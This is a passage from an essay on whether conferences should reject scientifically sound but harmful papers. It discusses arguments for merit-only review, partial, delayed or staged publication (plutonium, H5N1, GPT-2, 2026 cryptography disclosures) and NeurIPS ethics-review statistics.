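Cintaqia and colleagues base their case on harm from the research process. The people in the photographs suffer when researchers collect and share the images, even if nobody uses the finished software. Printing the pictures in a paper can add to this harm, but an editor can remove them without changing the results. Cintaqia and colleagues still want researchers to build systems that find and take down abusive images, but with pictures from people who agreed to contribute them and who help govern their use.

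Calls for conferences to refuse sound work because of its downstream impact are harder to find among the position papers. Mary Cummings's 2025 paper for the NeurIPS track, for example, calls for a ban on using generative AI to control weapons, which would limit deployment, not publication. Refusing papers because of their impact would also be harder on researchers than the reform that Cintaqia and colleagues want. Researchers working on nudity detection could obtain consent and continue their work, but researchers who developed a net-harmful voice-imitation method could not remove the danger without changing or withholding the method.

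## The case for judging only the science

Reviewers at computing conferences traditionally judged only the science, and nobody had much reason to defend the practice until 2020, when NeurIPS announced that it might reject a paper on ethical grounds "regardless of scientific quality or contribution". The rule, which Ofer (2020) reproduced in *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*, gave two examples: work that creates or reinforces unfair bias, and work with "a primary purpose of harm or injury".

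### The critics of 2020

Pedro Domingos, an emeritus professor of computer science at the University of Washington, attacked the policy on Twitter that December. He asked since when conferences had been "in the business of policing the perceived ethics of technical papers", and how they would keep ideological bias out of the reviews, as GeekWire reported. In *We must stop militant liberals from politicizing artificial intelligence* (The Spectator Australia, 2020), he complained that even a paper on speeding up an algorithm now needed a section on the social good and evil it might do. He also wrote that his opponents had mistaken his case against politicising AI for a claim that no ethical considerations are valid.

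In *Beating Back Cancel Culture* (Quillette, 2021), Domingos called the policy a use of "ideological litmus tests". He objected mainly to its example about unfair bias, because he sees most attempts to remove bias from algorithms as ways of favouring particular groups. He described the example about work intended to cause harm as less controversial.

On 29 December 2020, Domingos, Scott Aaronson, Judea Pearl and other researchers addressed *An Open Letter to the Communications of the ACM* (2020) to the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. They wanted the field to judge work "on the basis of scientific merit" and to keep debate free of "prior restraint as to topic or viewpoint". According to the petition *Reaffirm core principles of scientific inquiry*, 50 academics had signed the letter by the time they sent it in January 2021.

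The letter only partly supports merit-only review. Its signatories were protesting against boycotts, online mobs and attempts to get people fired, and they did not mention ethics review. They contrasted merit with a researcher's identity and personal views, not with a paper's effects on the world. But they also condemned attempts to stop researchers from exploring questions of their choice, and supporters of refusing harmful papers hope to discourage some research.

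The leaders of Domingos's old department objected to his language and to his dismissal of worries about technology that harms marginalised groups. They wanted researchers to consider potential harm, but wrote that it "does not necessarily negate the value of a given line of research". Much of the quarrel then moved on to the conference's name and the researcher Timnit Gebru's departure from Google, which have little to do with whether a conference should publish a paper that does more harm than good.

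### Unforeseen uses and free choice of problems

Michael Polanyi, a chemist and philosopher, had developed a fuller defence of scientific freedom decades earlier, in answer to people who wanted to direct British research towards public welfare. In *The Republic of Science*, Polanyi (1962) compared scientists to people assembling a huge jigsaw puzzle. They work fastest in sight of one another, because each can respond as soon as another fits a piece. A director who told everyone what to do would limit the whole group to what one person could think of. Scientists see one another's pieces mainly through publication, so Polanyi's system depends on "the unhindered publicity of their results".

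Polanyi also thought that nobody could foresee what a discovery would be good for. In January 1945 he appeared on a BBC programme with the philosopher Bertrand Russell, where somebody asked them about technical uses of Einstein's theory of relativity. Neither could think of any, although Einstein had published the theory forty years earlier. Within months the first atomic bomb exploded, releasing energy in accordance with Einstein's equation. Polanyi concluded that Einstein could not possibly have taken this into account when he chose his problem.

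Polanyi had seen planners try to do better. In 1945 the committee that funded British universities asked the Royal Society, the national academy of science, to list subjects that deserved more attention. Polanyi helped write the list for chemistry and found it vague and trivial. The exercise ended a year later with seven recommendations for new research schools, and the recommendations seem to have had almost no effect.

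The relativity story is awkward for defenders of publication because the use that nobody foresaw was a bomb. The route from theory to application was also unusually long. By Polanyi's count, scientists needed a dozen or more further major discoveries before they could build the weapon. A fraudster who uses voice-imitation software needs no further discoveries, because the software already does what its inventors designed it to do. Polanyi also left industrial and government laboratories out of his argument, but companies now help write many of the most influential papers in machine learning.

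Polanyi thought that societies could stop science but not direct it: "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it." His example was the Soviet Union, which halted genetics research for 25 years. A conference that refuses a harmful paper is trying to stop something, so Polanyi gives a reason to expect refusal to damage science, but no reason to think it would fail to prevent harm. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, likewise takes his warnings about economic influence on science seriously but wants a more moderate version of his main conclusions.

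### Harm as a matter for deployment

PULSE, a program from Duke University, turns a blurred picture of a face into a sharp one by generating a realistic face that matches the original when blurred. In June 2020 somebody gave it a low-resolution photograph of Barack Obama, and it produced the face of a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, blamed the training data, which was mainly pictures of white people. He added that this was a problem for engineers more than for researchers, because bias is "considerably more dire in a deployed product than in an academic paper".

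LeCun was discussing who should take care over data, not whether anyone should have refused the PULSE paper. Defenders of merit-only review can take his distinction further. A company that deploys a system knows who will use it, on whom and with what safeguards, while a reviewer can only guess. Lawmakers can let an amusement park use camera software to find a lost child and forbid the police to use it on demonstrators, but a conference that rejects the method rejects it for both purposes. *California Reframes AI Regulations*, a commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, likewise recommends regulating how people use AI models instead of the models themselves.

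Critics answered that researchers do more than write papers. Alex Polozov pointed out that they also release their models for others to embed as they see fit, in one of many replies that Andrey Kurenkov collected for The Gradient. LeCun partly agreed, accepting that anyone who builds on another person's trained model inherits its biases. PULSE, for example, relied on an existing face generator called StyleGAN. Its creators later added a note to their paper saying that StyleGAN produces white faces much more often than faces of people of colour, according to *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges on AI Bias* (Synced, 2020). David Ha, a scientist at Google, added that researchers who measure progress on biased data will favour methods that suit such data, and that engineers can't fix this simply by retraining.

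Plenty of research does reach people who want to apply it. *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (2023) links more than 19,000 computer vision papers to over 23,000 later patents. Of the papers and patents its researchers annotated, 90% enabled somebody to extract data about people, and only 1% were aimed solely at things other than humans. A patent may never lead to a product, and an inventor who cites a paper may not have needed it. Still, these figures make it difficult to treat research as separate from its application.

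None of this defeats the argument about deployment, because a company could test a model for bias before embedding it, and a law could require the test. The argument is weaker when applied to people who ignore the law. Telephone fraud is already a crime, so a rule about deploying voice-imitation software would do little to restrain a fraudster. The argument is also weaker for governments that persecute their citizens, since they write their own rules. Regulating deployment works best against harm by lawful companies in countries with competent regulators, and Michael Kearns, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks regulators are still struggling to catch up with the technology.

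### Publication as a warning

In 2017 Michal Kosinski of Stanford University and his co-author Yilun Wang caused an outcry with a program that predicted sexual orientation from photographs of faces. They had trained it on more than 35,000 images of people who described themselves as gay or straight. Given photographs of one gay and one straight person, it correctly told them apart 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. People shown the photographs did little better than chance.

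*A Word from the Coauthor about a Recent Peer-Reviewed Study* (Kosinski, 2017) defends the work as an urgent warning. It argues that governments and companies already knew what face recognition could reveal, while the public and policymakers did not. "We exposed an existing risk, but played no part in creating it," Kosinski wrote. *Author Note*, by Kosinski and Wang, adds that they used standard tools and public data, so their work gave no advantage to anyone who wanted to invade people's privacy. It also describes an earlier warning that they believe worked. In 2013 Kosinski showed that a computer could infer intimate traits from people's Facebook likes, and within weeks Facebook stopped showing likes publicly by default. The timing fits their account but does not prove that the 2013 paper caused the change.

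Kosinski and Wang's claim about giving no advantage is harder to accept. Someone may own a tool without knowing that it works for a particular purpose. Kosinski and Wang illustrated how well theirs works with a group of 1,000 men, 70 of whom are gay. Among the 100 men the program rates most likely to be gay, 47 are, compared with seven in a random hundred. Among the top ten, nine are. The result is a good warning because it is surprising, but it could also be news to a police force in a country that punishes homosexuality, which could learn from these figures that the method is worth trying.

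A warning also helps only if people can act on it. Kosinski and Wang wanted to give people a chance to protect themselves, but they conceded that few would be willing to cover their faces and that even the best privacy laws would not protect everybody. They hoped societies would become more tolerant, but that hope does little to protect people who live in intolerant ones.

Kearns accepts the warning argument up to a point. He worries about a steady stream of intrusive studies whose authors all say "I'm just pointing these things out", until the phrase becomes a ritual excuse. Repetition has some value, since policymakers may reasonably distrust a single study. But two later teams have already replicated Kosinski and Wang's result, and another paper that only raised the accuracy would tell the public little new and give an abuser a better tool.

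Researchers can also warn people without publishing a full method. Katie Shilton, an information scientist at the University of Maryland, has suggested working with journalists and leaving out much of the technical detail. De Block and Conix (2022), in *Responsible Dissemination in Sexual Orientation Research*, discussed the Kosinski case and found good reasons to limit at least the spread of applied research on the causes of homosexuality. Kosinski and Wang insist their study was not about causes, so they could deny that such a limit applies to it.

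The warning argument fits merit-only review badly, because reviewers who accept a paper to alert the public have judged its downstream impact to be good. Paul Pfleiderer, a dean at Stanford's business school, defended the study on grounds more consistent with merit-only review, saying that publication lets other academics scrutinise the findings and methods.

### What reviewers know

Conferences choose most of their reviewers for technical knowledge. Polanyi explained why this works for science. No scientist understands more than a small part of it, but each can judge neighboring fields, and these overlaps create a common standard. A speech researcher can therefore assess a paper on signal processing but may know nothing about telephone fraud, and colleagues who would catch a mistake in the mathematics are no better at spotting a bad guess about criminals.

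Hullman raised a similar doubt about authors in *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024). She thinks machine-learning researchers are less likely than humanities scholars to be skilled at social and ethical problems, and she would have them cite specialists' work on the dangers instead of improvising. Shilton, who chaired a research ethics committee for conferences on human-computer interaction, says reviewers understand the technology well, which helps them notice problems, but many have no training in research ethics. She also finds it much harder to say that a line of research should not exist than to criticize how it was done.

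A conference can recruit people with other training, as NeurIPS does for ethics review. Rumman Chowdhury, formerly head of responsible AI at Accenture, told Domingos's readers that qualitative methods have their own rigour and that critics like him lack the humility to admit they don't have those skills. She is probably right that a trained ethicist will recognise harms that an engineer misses. But to judge whether a paper does net harm, reviewers must also estimate how often the harm will happen and how large the benefits will be. For the voice-imitation paper, they would need some knowledge of crime, medicine and the software market, and few ethicists have all three.

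### When the reviewers already agree

Suppose that reviewers and authors agree that the voice-imitation paper is net harmful. The warning argument then no longer supports publication, because they have already counted the value of alerting the public. The argument from unforeseen uses also becomes much weaker, because their verdict already allows for uncertainty. A defender of publication can still point out that reviewers who trained in the same field may share blind spots, so their agreement proves little. But that is a reason to doubt the verdict, and the 2018 question assumes the verdict is correct.

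The division of labour still holds, because it is about who has the authority to decide. A fire inspector who believes that tobacco kills people must still pass a tobacconist's shop that meets the fire code. The town council decides whether to allow tobacconists, and being right about tobacco does not give the inspector that power. Reviewers are in a similar position, since nobody elected them and the people who would gain or lose from voice-imitation software have no say in who sits on a programme committee.

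If the reviewers had expected regulators to stop most of the fraud, they would have counted that as mitigation and probably would not have judged the paper net harmful. So anyone who relies on the division of labour must be willing to leave the matter to legislators even while expecting them to fail. Reviewers could still lobby for a better law, as the fire inspector could, but people would be losing money to fraudsters in the meantime.

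The argument from principle, that scientists should publish every sound result whatever its effects, also holds up. One reason is that gaps in the published record mislead people. If journals had rejected every study in which a program detected sexual orientation from people's faces and accepted every study in which one failed, readers would have concluded that faces don't reveal it. Scientists who know that conferences reject some sound results also can't assume that a missing result is one nobody has found. Reviewers who consider one paper at a time will probably overlook this damage, because each rejection adds so little to it.

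Supporters of refusal could reply that reviewers should include the damage refusals cause in their calculation, and that a conference could limit this damage by announcing the subject of each paper it refuses. Defenders of judging only the science who accept this reply have to show that the remaining damage outweighs the harm refusals prevent. They could instead argue that scientists owe the public the truth regardless of the consequences. No forecast of harm can refute that position, but anyone who holds it has to accept publishing some very dangerous papers.

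### An exception for mass-casualty weapons

Someone who thinks that scientists must publish every sound result would have to accept a sound paper explaining how a small group with ordinary equipment could make a disease capable of killing millions. If they rejected it, they would be conceding, as with Kitcher's explosive recipe, that some harms outweigh the value of a true result.

Dividing the labour between reviewers and legislators still allows some research to be restricted. A legislature could forbid the publication of instructions for such weapons, and reviewers would then only have to decide whether a paper contained them, without weighing its harms against its benefits. Polanyi himself thought it conceivable that people might come to abhor the progress of science and stop whole branches of it. The voice-imitation paper would remain publishable until legislators decided otherwise.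 Legislators cannot ban a danger that nobody has imagined, but a conference that received an unexpectedly dangerous paper could hold it back and alert a public authority, which would make the final decision.

NeurIPS's phrase about a primary purpose of harm suggests an exception based on intention, which even Domingos found less controversial. Reviewers can often tell from a paper what its authors intended, without predicting its effects, but intention is a poor guide to danger. Researchers who make a virus more infectious may be trying to develop a vaccine, while researchers who improve a missile's aim intend it to injure people and may be working for a lawful army. Reviewers who applied the phrase literally could reject the missile paper and accept the virus paper.

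An exception for serious harm in general would be much harder to limit. Reviewers would have to estimate how much fraud or surveillance each method was likely to cause, which defenders of merit-only review don't want them to do.

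## Publishing in part, later or to fewer people

When reviewers call a paper net harmful, they are judging the full version, released to everyone on a set date. A version that leaves something out, appears later or goes to fewer people may do more good than harm, so the conference has options besides publishing the paper whole or rejecting it.

In the running example, the voice-imitation paper has benefits of 40 and harms of 100. Suppose its authors describe the method but withhold the code, and the engineers who help patients need extra months to rebuild it, which lowers the benefits to 30. The paper would then do more good than harm if withholding the code prevented more than 70% of the harm. The share prevented depends on how many fraudsters could rebuild the program themselves or buy it from someone else who had rebuilt it.

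### What authors can hold back

Authors can combine any of the following measures.

| Measure | Harm it reduces | Cost in checking and reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Add a warning | Careless use, and harm to people who would otherwise be unprepared | None |
| Withhold the code or the trained model | Misuse by people who can't build the method themselves | Others must rebuild it, and can't tell whether a failure is their fault |
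| Remove parts of the method | Misuse by skilled people who need the missing steps | Outsiders can't repeat the work and must trust the referees |
| Delay until a defence exists | Misuse before people can protect themselves | Nobody outside can check the result in the meantime |
| Release in stages | Sudden misuse on a large scale | Outsiders can test only the weaker versions at first |
| Give the details to vetted readers | Misuse by anyone the gatekeeper excludes | Only approved people can check the work |

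A conference can impose several of these measures by making them a condition of acceptance, as NeurIPS has sometimes done. Security conferences commonly expect authors to warn affected companies before they publish. Vetted access is harder to arrange, because somebody has to store the full paper and judge applicants for years.

When a paper withholds its method, how well others can check the result depends on whether the authors can demonstrate it without explaining it. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, compares two attacks in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026). One runs in a few hours against a weaker version of its target, so anybody with the code can confirm that it recovers secret keys. The other only speeds up an attack that remains impractical, so checking it takes a formal proof and usually an expert who can tell whether the proof establishes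 the right statement. The voice-imitation method is easy to demonstrate. Reviewers could send the authors a recording of a voice and a sentence, then listen to the imitation. They could confirm that the method works, but other researchers still couldn't improve it.

Delay can change the result of the earlier calculation about the detector of imitated voices. If there is an even chance that a detector will arrive and remove 80% of the harm, publishing now has an average net impact of −20. Waiting has an average net impact of +10, minus whatever patients lose during the wait, because the authors publish at +20 if the detector arrives and never publish if it doesn't. If the detector would remove only half of the harm, waiting achieves nothing, because the paper would still be net harmful when the detector arrived.

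### Plutonium, 1941 to 1946

Early in 1939 physicists in Paris and New York found that a uranium atom releases neutrons when it splits. Those neutrons might split further atoms and start a chain reaction. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, feared a German bomb and tried to persuade laboratories outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject. Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, reconstructed the plan from letters and interviews. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who made each discovery first, but the journals would not print them, and cooperating laboratories would exchange the manuscripts privately.

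The leading American and British physicists agreed to it. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris did not, partly because they doubted that everyone else would keep to such a pact. On 22 April 1939 they published an estimate that each split atom releases between three and four neutrons. The estimate was too high, but it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Germany wrote to two government departments about this possibility, and George Thomson alerted the British government.

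A second attempt succeeded in 1940, after war had begun in Europe. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin asked journal editors to send him fission papers they had doubts about publishing, and a small committee of physicists decided by post which ones to hold back. Breit promised that these papers would eventually be printed with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. No law required this. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (Smyth, 1945), the official account of the bomb project, called the arrangement "very successful in preventing publication".

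Physicists held back the discovery of plutonium, among other results. Glenn Seaborg, Edwin McMillan and two colleagues sent the journal *Physical Review* a letter about a suspected new element in January 1941 and a second letter confirming it in March. The journal printed both in April 1946. *Radioactive Element 94 from deuterons on uranium* (Seaborg, McMillan and colleagues, 1946) carries a note giving its original date of receipt and explaining that it was "voluntarily withheld from publication until the end of the war". By then the secret had little value, since Smyth's account had discussed plutonium within days of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The editor, John Tate, still asked two senior physicists whether he should go ahead, according to letters reprinted in APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024). The discoverers still received credit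 despite the delay, and Seaborg and McMillan shared a Nobel Prize in 1951.

It is hard to say how much the Germans would have gained from the plutonium letters, but the evidence is better for another paper. In 1940 Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons, which was critical for building a reactor, and Fermi reluctantly agreed to keep the result secret. German scientists made their own measurement, got it wrong and gave up on carbon. They turned to a much rarer material and never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing the Fermi and Anderson result might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

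Withholding papers can also reveal information. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on fission, and he wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb.

Breit had advantages that no computing conference has. Only a few laboratories could do the experiments, nearly all the physicists he wrote to feared the same enemy, and the government soon employed most of them on war work, where they had other reasons to keep quiet.

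### Bird flu, 2011 to 2012

In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin separately altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not pass from person to person. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. American officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review both. The board could give advice but could not stop the journals from publishing, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*.

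In December 2011 the board voted unanimously against full publication, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. It recommended that the journals print the papers without the details that others would need to repeat the experiments. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* quotes the board's reason, that "the harm exceeded the benefits of publication". The 2018 question uses almost the same terms.

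Redaction would have kept the details from health officials who were watching wild birds for dangerous mutations, so the plan also included access for vetted people. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* describes the intention to give authorised researchers all the details, but nobody set up a way to do it. In February 2012, after a meeting at the World Health Organization, 22 scientists and officials from 11 countries called for full publication.

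The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that the board unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and voted 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's after further scientific review and revision. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

The board said it dropped its call for redaction because new information had "changed the board's risk-benefit calculation", as CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reported. Ken Berns, a board member, gave a second reason in *One Study, Two Paths*, which was that there was no good international system for passing the details to people who needed them, and no agency was willing to run one. A conference run by volunteers, with a new chair each year, would find it even harder to set up such a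 system than a government board did.

### GPT-2 and a program for writing comments, 2019

OpenAI brought staged release to wide attention with GPT-2, a language model that continues text that a user gives it. In February 2019 the company described the model but released only a small version, with 124 million parameters (numbers adjusted during training). It withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion, because it feared people would use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released two intermediate versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

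OpenAI and its academic partners studied the risks in the meantime. In November the company reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it had found people discussing misuse on public forums. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing, and they gave the full version 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest version 6.72. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full version's output, which the company considered too low to rely on alone.

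These findings could mean that the fears were exaggerated, or that the slow release discouraged the people OpenAI was worried about. A competent propagandist also would not have discussed the work on a public forum. It is clearer that the restriction could not have lasted much longer. In August 2019 two computer scientists from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. Before then, anyone who wanted to check OpenAI's claims about the full model would have had to spend a similar sum.

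That same year a leading conference on language technology published *Read, Attend and Comment*, by Ze Yang, Can Xu and two colleagues at Beihang University and Microsoft. Their program picks out the important points in a news article and writes a reader's comment about them. The published paper notes that people expect comments to come from other people, and warns that somebody could use the technique to fake public opinion for political ends. The authors did not release their code.

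Withholding the comment program's code gives less protection than withholding GPT-2 did. The large GPT-2 model was expensive to train, whereas the comment program uses standard parts that the paper describes. A political operative with a competent programmer could build it from that description, and would learn nothing new from the warning. The warning may still have helped newspapers that hadn't thought about automated comments.

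### Codebreaking, 2026

Restricting publication is especially difficult in cryptography, because results can endanger systems that take years to replace. In March 2026 a team at Google announced a more efficient way for a future quantum computer to break the elliptic-curve cryptography that protects Bitcoin and many other systems. The team estimated that it would need about a twentieth as many qubits, the basic units of such a machine, as people had thought. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, explained why the team kept its circuits secret and instead published a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the team has the circuits without revealing them. The accompanying paper, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), acknowledges that estimates without supporting data "can appear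 unscientific".

Google's zero-knowledge proof was meant to let others check its result without seeing the circuit, and it mostly did. But two weeks later the security company Trail of Bits exploited bugs in Google's code to forge a proof that it had an even better circuit, as it describes in *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026). Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims still held.

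The secret lasted two months. André Schrottenloher, a researcher in Rennes, worked out similarly efficient circuits from the Google team's earlier papers on a different problem. Craig Gidney, who had found the original improvement, congratulated him in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) and concluded, "We should just publish openly." Gidney argued that announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem, and that knowing a solution exists can be enough to find it. This secret was easy to uncover because the team had already published the main technique, but Gidney would not have expected even a better-kept one to last long.

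Anthropic had to make similar decisions about results that its AI models found. In July it openly published attacks on two encryption methods. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that it did so because the attacks did not affect any system in use. It later found further results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind several new standards meant to resist quantum computers. It shared these with members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of outside experts, two weeks before publishing them on 30 November.

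The panel's report, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), appeared the same day. It found that the main attack, which needs a quantum computer, would take vastly more computation against the current standards than older attacks that are already far from feasible. Even 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations would not be nearly enough. The panel expected the attack to improve, and advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards but to choose high security levels. On 3 December NIST (2026), the American agency that sets the standards, said it remained confident in them. Full publication put nobody in immediate danger and gave designers of such systems useful information.

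The companies treated a second set of discoveries differently. In *Feds*, Matishak and Martin (2026) reported a 2 December warning from American security agencies that AI companies had disclosed weaknesses in "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Three days after the warning, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that they had separately found flaws in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. They said they had promptly told the government, had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public and said the flaws did not affect the new standards. Both companies are moving their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027.

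The difference in treatment is reasonable because the lattice attack endangers nobody at present, while the other flaws are in cryptography that people rely on now. A replacement already exists, so secrecy gives organisations time to install it. But the flaws may not stay secret for long. Two laboratories found such flaws independently, and they acknowledge in their statement that laboratories outside America also do research. Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at MIT who co-founded an encryption company, supports caution in disclosure, but in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) she doubts that anyone can confine mathematical discoveries to a few laboratories.

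Partial disclosure caused problems before the companies explained themselves. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complained that the experts who knew the details were sworn to secrecy, so everyone else had to guess. Filippo Valsorda, a respected programmer, studied which methods the government had told its suppliers to remove and inferred what kind of attack the companies might have found. Soghoian feared that panic would push organisations into a rushed and expensive upgrade that could take important systems down. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, reported that a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets.

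### When restriction can replace refusal

A conference doesn't need to refuse a paper if the authors can separate the dangerous part from the valuable part, or if a short delay would give people time to put a defence in place. Refusing such a paper would prevent no more harm than restricting it, and would lose the benefits of the restricted version. The voice-imitation paper could well be such a case. It is already widely known that computers can imitate voices, and what most fraudsters lack is convenient software. If the authors withheld the software from the public and gave it only to hospitals that agreed to protect it, patients would keep much of the benefit.

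Withholding research has to gain enough time to prepare a defence. Secrecy about plutonium lasted about five years, OpenAI kept its lead with GPT-2 for six months, and Google's circuits stayed secret for two months. Two months is enough to repair many programs, but not to replace the cryptography in every bank. Whether attackers or defenders gain more from open publication also varies by field.

Withholding the details of a paper doesn't work when the idea itself is dangerous. The French physicists of 1939 did not explain how to build a bomb, but their rough count of neutrons was enough to set governments to work. Similarly, a hostile police force would need only the abstract of Kosinski and Wang's paper on sexual orientation, because it could hire an engineer to work out the method. Removing the method from either paper would have made it harder to check but hardly less dangerous. If such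 a paper is net harmful, a conference can only withhold all of it, and this helps only while the idea is still secret. Fouchier had already described his experiments at a scientific meeting in Malta in September 2011, before the board reviewed his paper, and computer scientists often post their papers online before a conference has assigned reviewers.

Withholding code also does little to stop wealthy users. A fraudster may give up without it, but a company that wants to sell surveillance software can hire the authors.

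## What conferences have refused since 2020

Several computing conferences can now reject a paper on ethical grounds, and a few have reported how often they do it. But chairs rarely publish their reasons, so it is often hard to tell whether they refused a sound paper because of the harm it might lead to or because of some other problem, such as missing consent.

### A program for recognising criminals

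In May 2020 Harrisburg University in Pennsylvania announced that two professors and a doctoral student had written software that could predict from a photograph of a face whether somebody was likely to be a criminal. The university claimed that the program was 80% accurate and had no racial bias, and said that Springer Nature would publish their paper. In June more than a thousand researchers and other experts signed an open letter from the Coalition for Critical Technology urging Springer to drop it. Springer replied that it had never accepted the paper. The researchers had submitted it to a conference whose proceedings Springer was due to publish, and the series editor had rejected it after peer review. Springer dated that decision to 16 June, about a week before the letter appeared, and kept the reviews confidential.

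The signatories' main objection was both scientific and ethical. A program of this kind has to learn from pictures of people who have been arrested or convicted, so it learns whom the authorities pursue, which is not the same as who commits crimes. Police who trusted it would suspect innocent people for resembling the people police already arrest. Here the scientific flaw causes the harm, and a reviewer could have rejected the paper on scientific grounds alone. The case is therefore no precedent for refusing the voice-imitation paper, which is harmful because its method works.

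The letter also asked all publishers to refuse similar studies in future, which would ban a named category of research. Such a ban is easier to defend here than in most fields, because if the signatories are right that no available data could make the project sound, publishers would lose no good science by following it.

### NeurIPS in 2020

NeurIPS first used its power to reject sound papers on ethical grounds in 2020. Michael Littman, the conference's communications chair, explained the procedure in VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact and financial conflicts*. Reviewers would judge each paper on its technical contribution alone. If somebody flagged a paper, ethics reviewers would also read it, and the conference would accept it only with their approval.

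The organisers recruited an ethics adviser and 22 ethics reviewers, and gave them only the 13 flagged papers that had strong technical reviews. Computational Complexity's *The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on a theoretical computer science blog, reproduces the organisers' account of the results. The organisers rejected four of the papers for ethical reasons and accepted seven conditionally, so the other two were presumably accepted without conditions. Some of the seven needed thoroughly revised impact statements that discussed risks and mitigations more clearly. Others needed changes to the research, such as removing a problematic dataset.

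The four rejected papers are the most likely to have been refused because of their impact, since reviewers had already found the science strong. But the organisers gave no reasons for the individual decisions. They had invited reviewers to flag papers with "undue risk of harm", which could mean downstream impact. Reviewers could also flag papers whose methods might increase unfair bias through improper use of data, which is a fault in the research itself. The blog's author, Lance Fortnow, thought the rejections might be legitimate if the researchers had broken professional rules or unknowingly relied on biased data. He was uneasy about organisers rejecting papers because they dislike the results or research questions.

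The organisers accepted seven papers on condition that the problem was fixed, so they probably thought that the other four could not be fixed in the time available, or that no change would be enough. Only in the second case would those four resemble the paper in the 2018 question.

### Flags and rejections from 2021 to 2023

In 2021 NeurIPS sent every flagged paper to ethics reviewers, including papers likely to fail on their science. Technical reviewers could tick one or more types of concern, including inappropriate applications and impact. Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021) recruited 105 ethics reviewers and described the reviews as "educational, not prohibitive" in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*. The main-track figures below come from Bengio and colleagues for 2021 and from NeurIPS (2023) for the other two years.

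| Year | Submissions | Flagged for ethics review | Flagged for inappropriate applications and impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 9,122 | 265 (2.9%) | 52 |
| 2022 | 10,411 | 362 (3.5%) | 47 |
| 2023 | 12,345 | 395 (3.2%) | 76 |

Reviewers raised applications and impact in roughly an eighth to a fifth of the papers they flagged. The true share of worries about downstream impact is probably higher, since a flag for discrimination may also concern the effects of using the method. The 2022 figures are uncertain too. That year's chairs counted 419 flagged papers in the main track, while the lower number comes from a table that their successors marked as preliminary.

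When ethics reviewers found a problem in 2021, they often recommended only that the authors think about it and discuss it in the paper. They commonly asked this of authors whose programs generated realistic text or faces or converted one voice into another, because such programs could help people spread misinformation. The voice-imitation paper would probably have received the same request. Other authors had to run further experiments, use a different dataset or restrict who could obtain their code.

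NeurIPS made acceptance conditional for eight papers because of serious problems, and eventually accepted all eight. It rejected one other paper on ethical grounds because the chairs decided that its authors could not realistically make the required changes before the deadline for final versions. A journal might have given them another six months. The chairs evidently had changes in mind that would have made the paper acceptable, so they did not reject it for being harmful on balance however it was revised. In the conference's separate datasets track, reviewers flagged ten papers and the organisers rejected one, partly for ethical reasons.

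NeurIPS accepted 16% of flagged papers, compared with 25.6% of all submissions. At the overall rate, it would have accepted about 68 of the 265 flagged papers, but it accepted only about 42. That gap of roughly 25 papers is much bigger than the single formal rejection. Part of the gap has reasons other than harm. Reviewers flagged some papers for plagiarism or because they disliked how the results were presented, and authors withdrew 29% of flagged papers, compared with 20% of all submissions. But some reviewers may have given a paper a lower score because they thought it harmful. If so, conferences refuse more papers because of their impact than official counts suggest, and the authors may never learn why.

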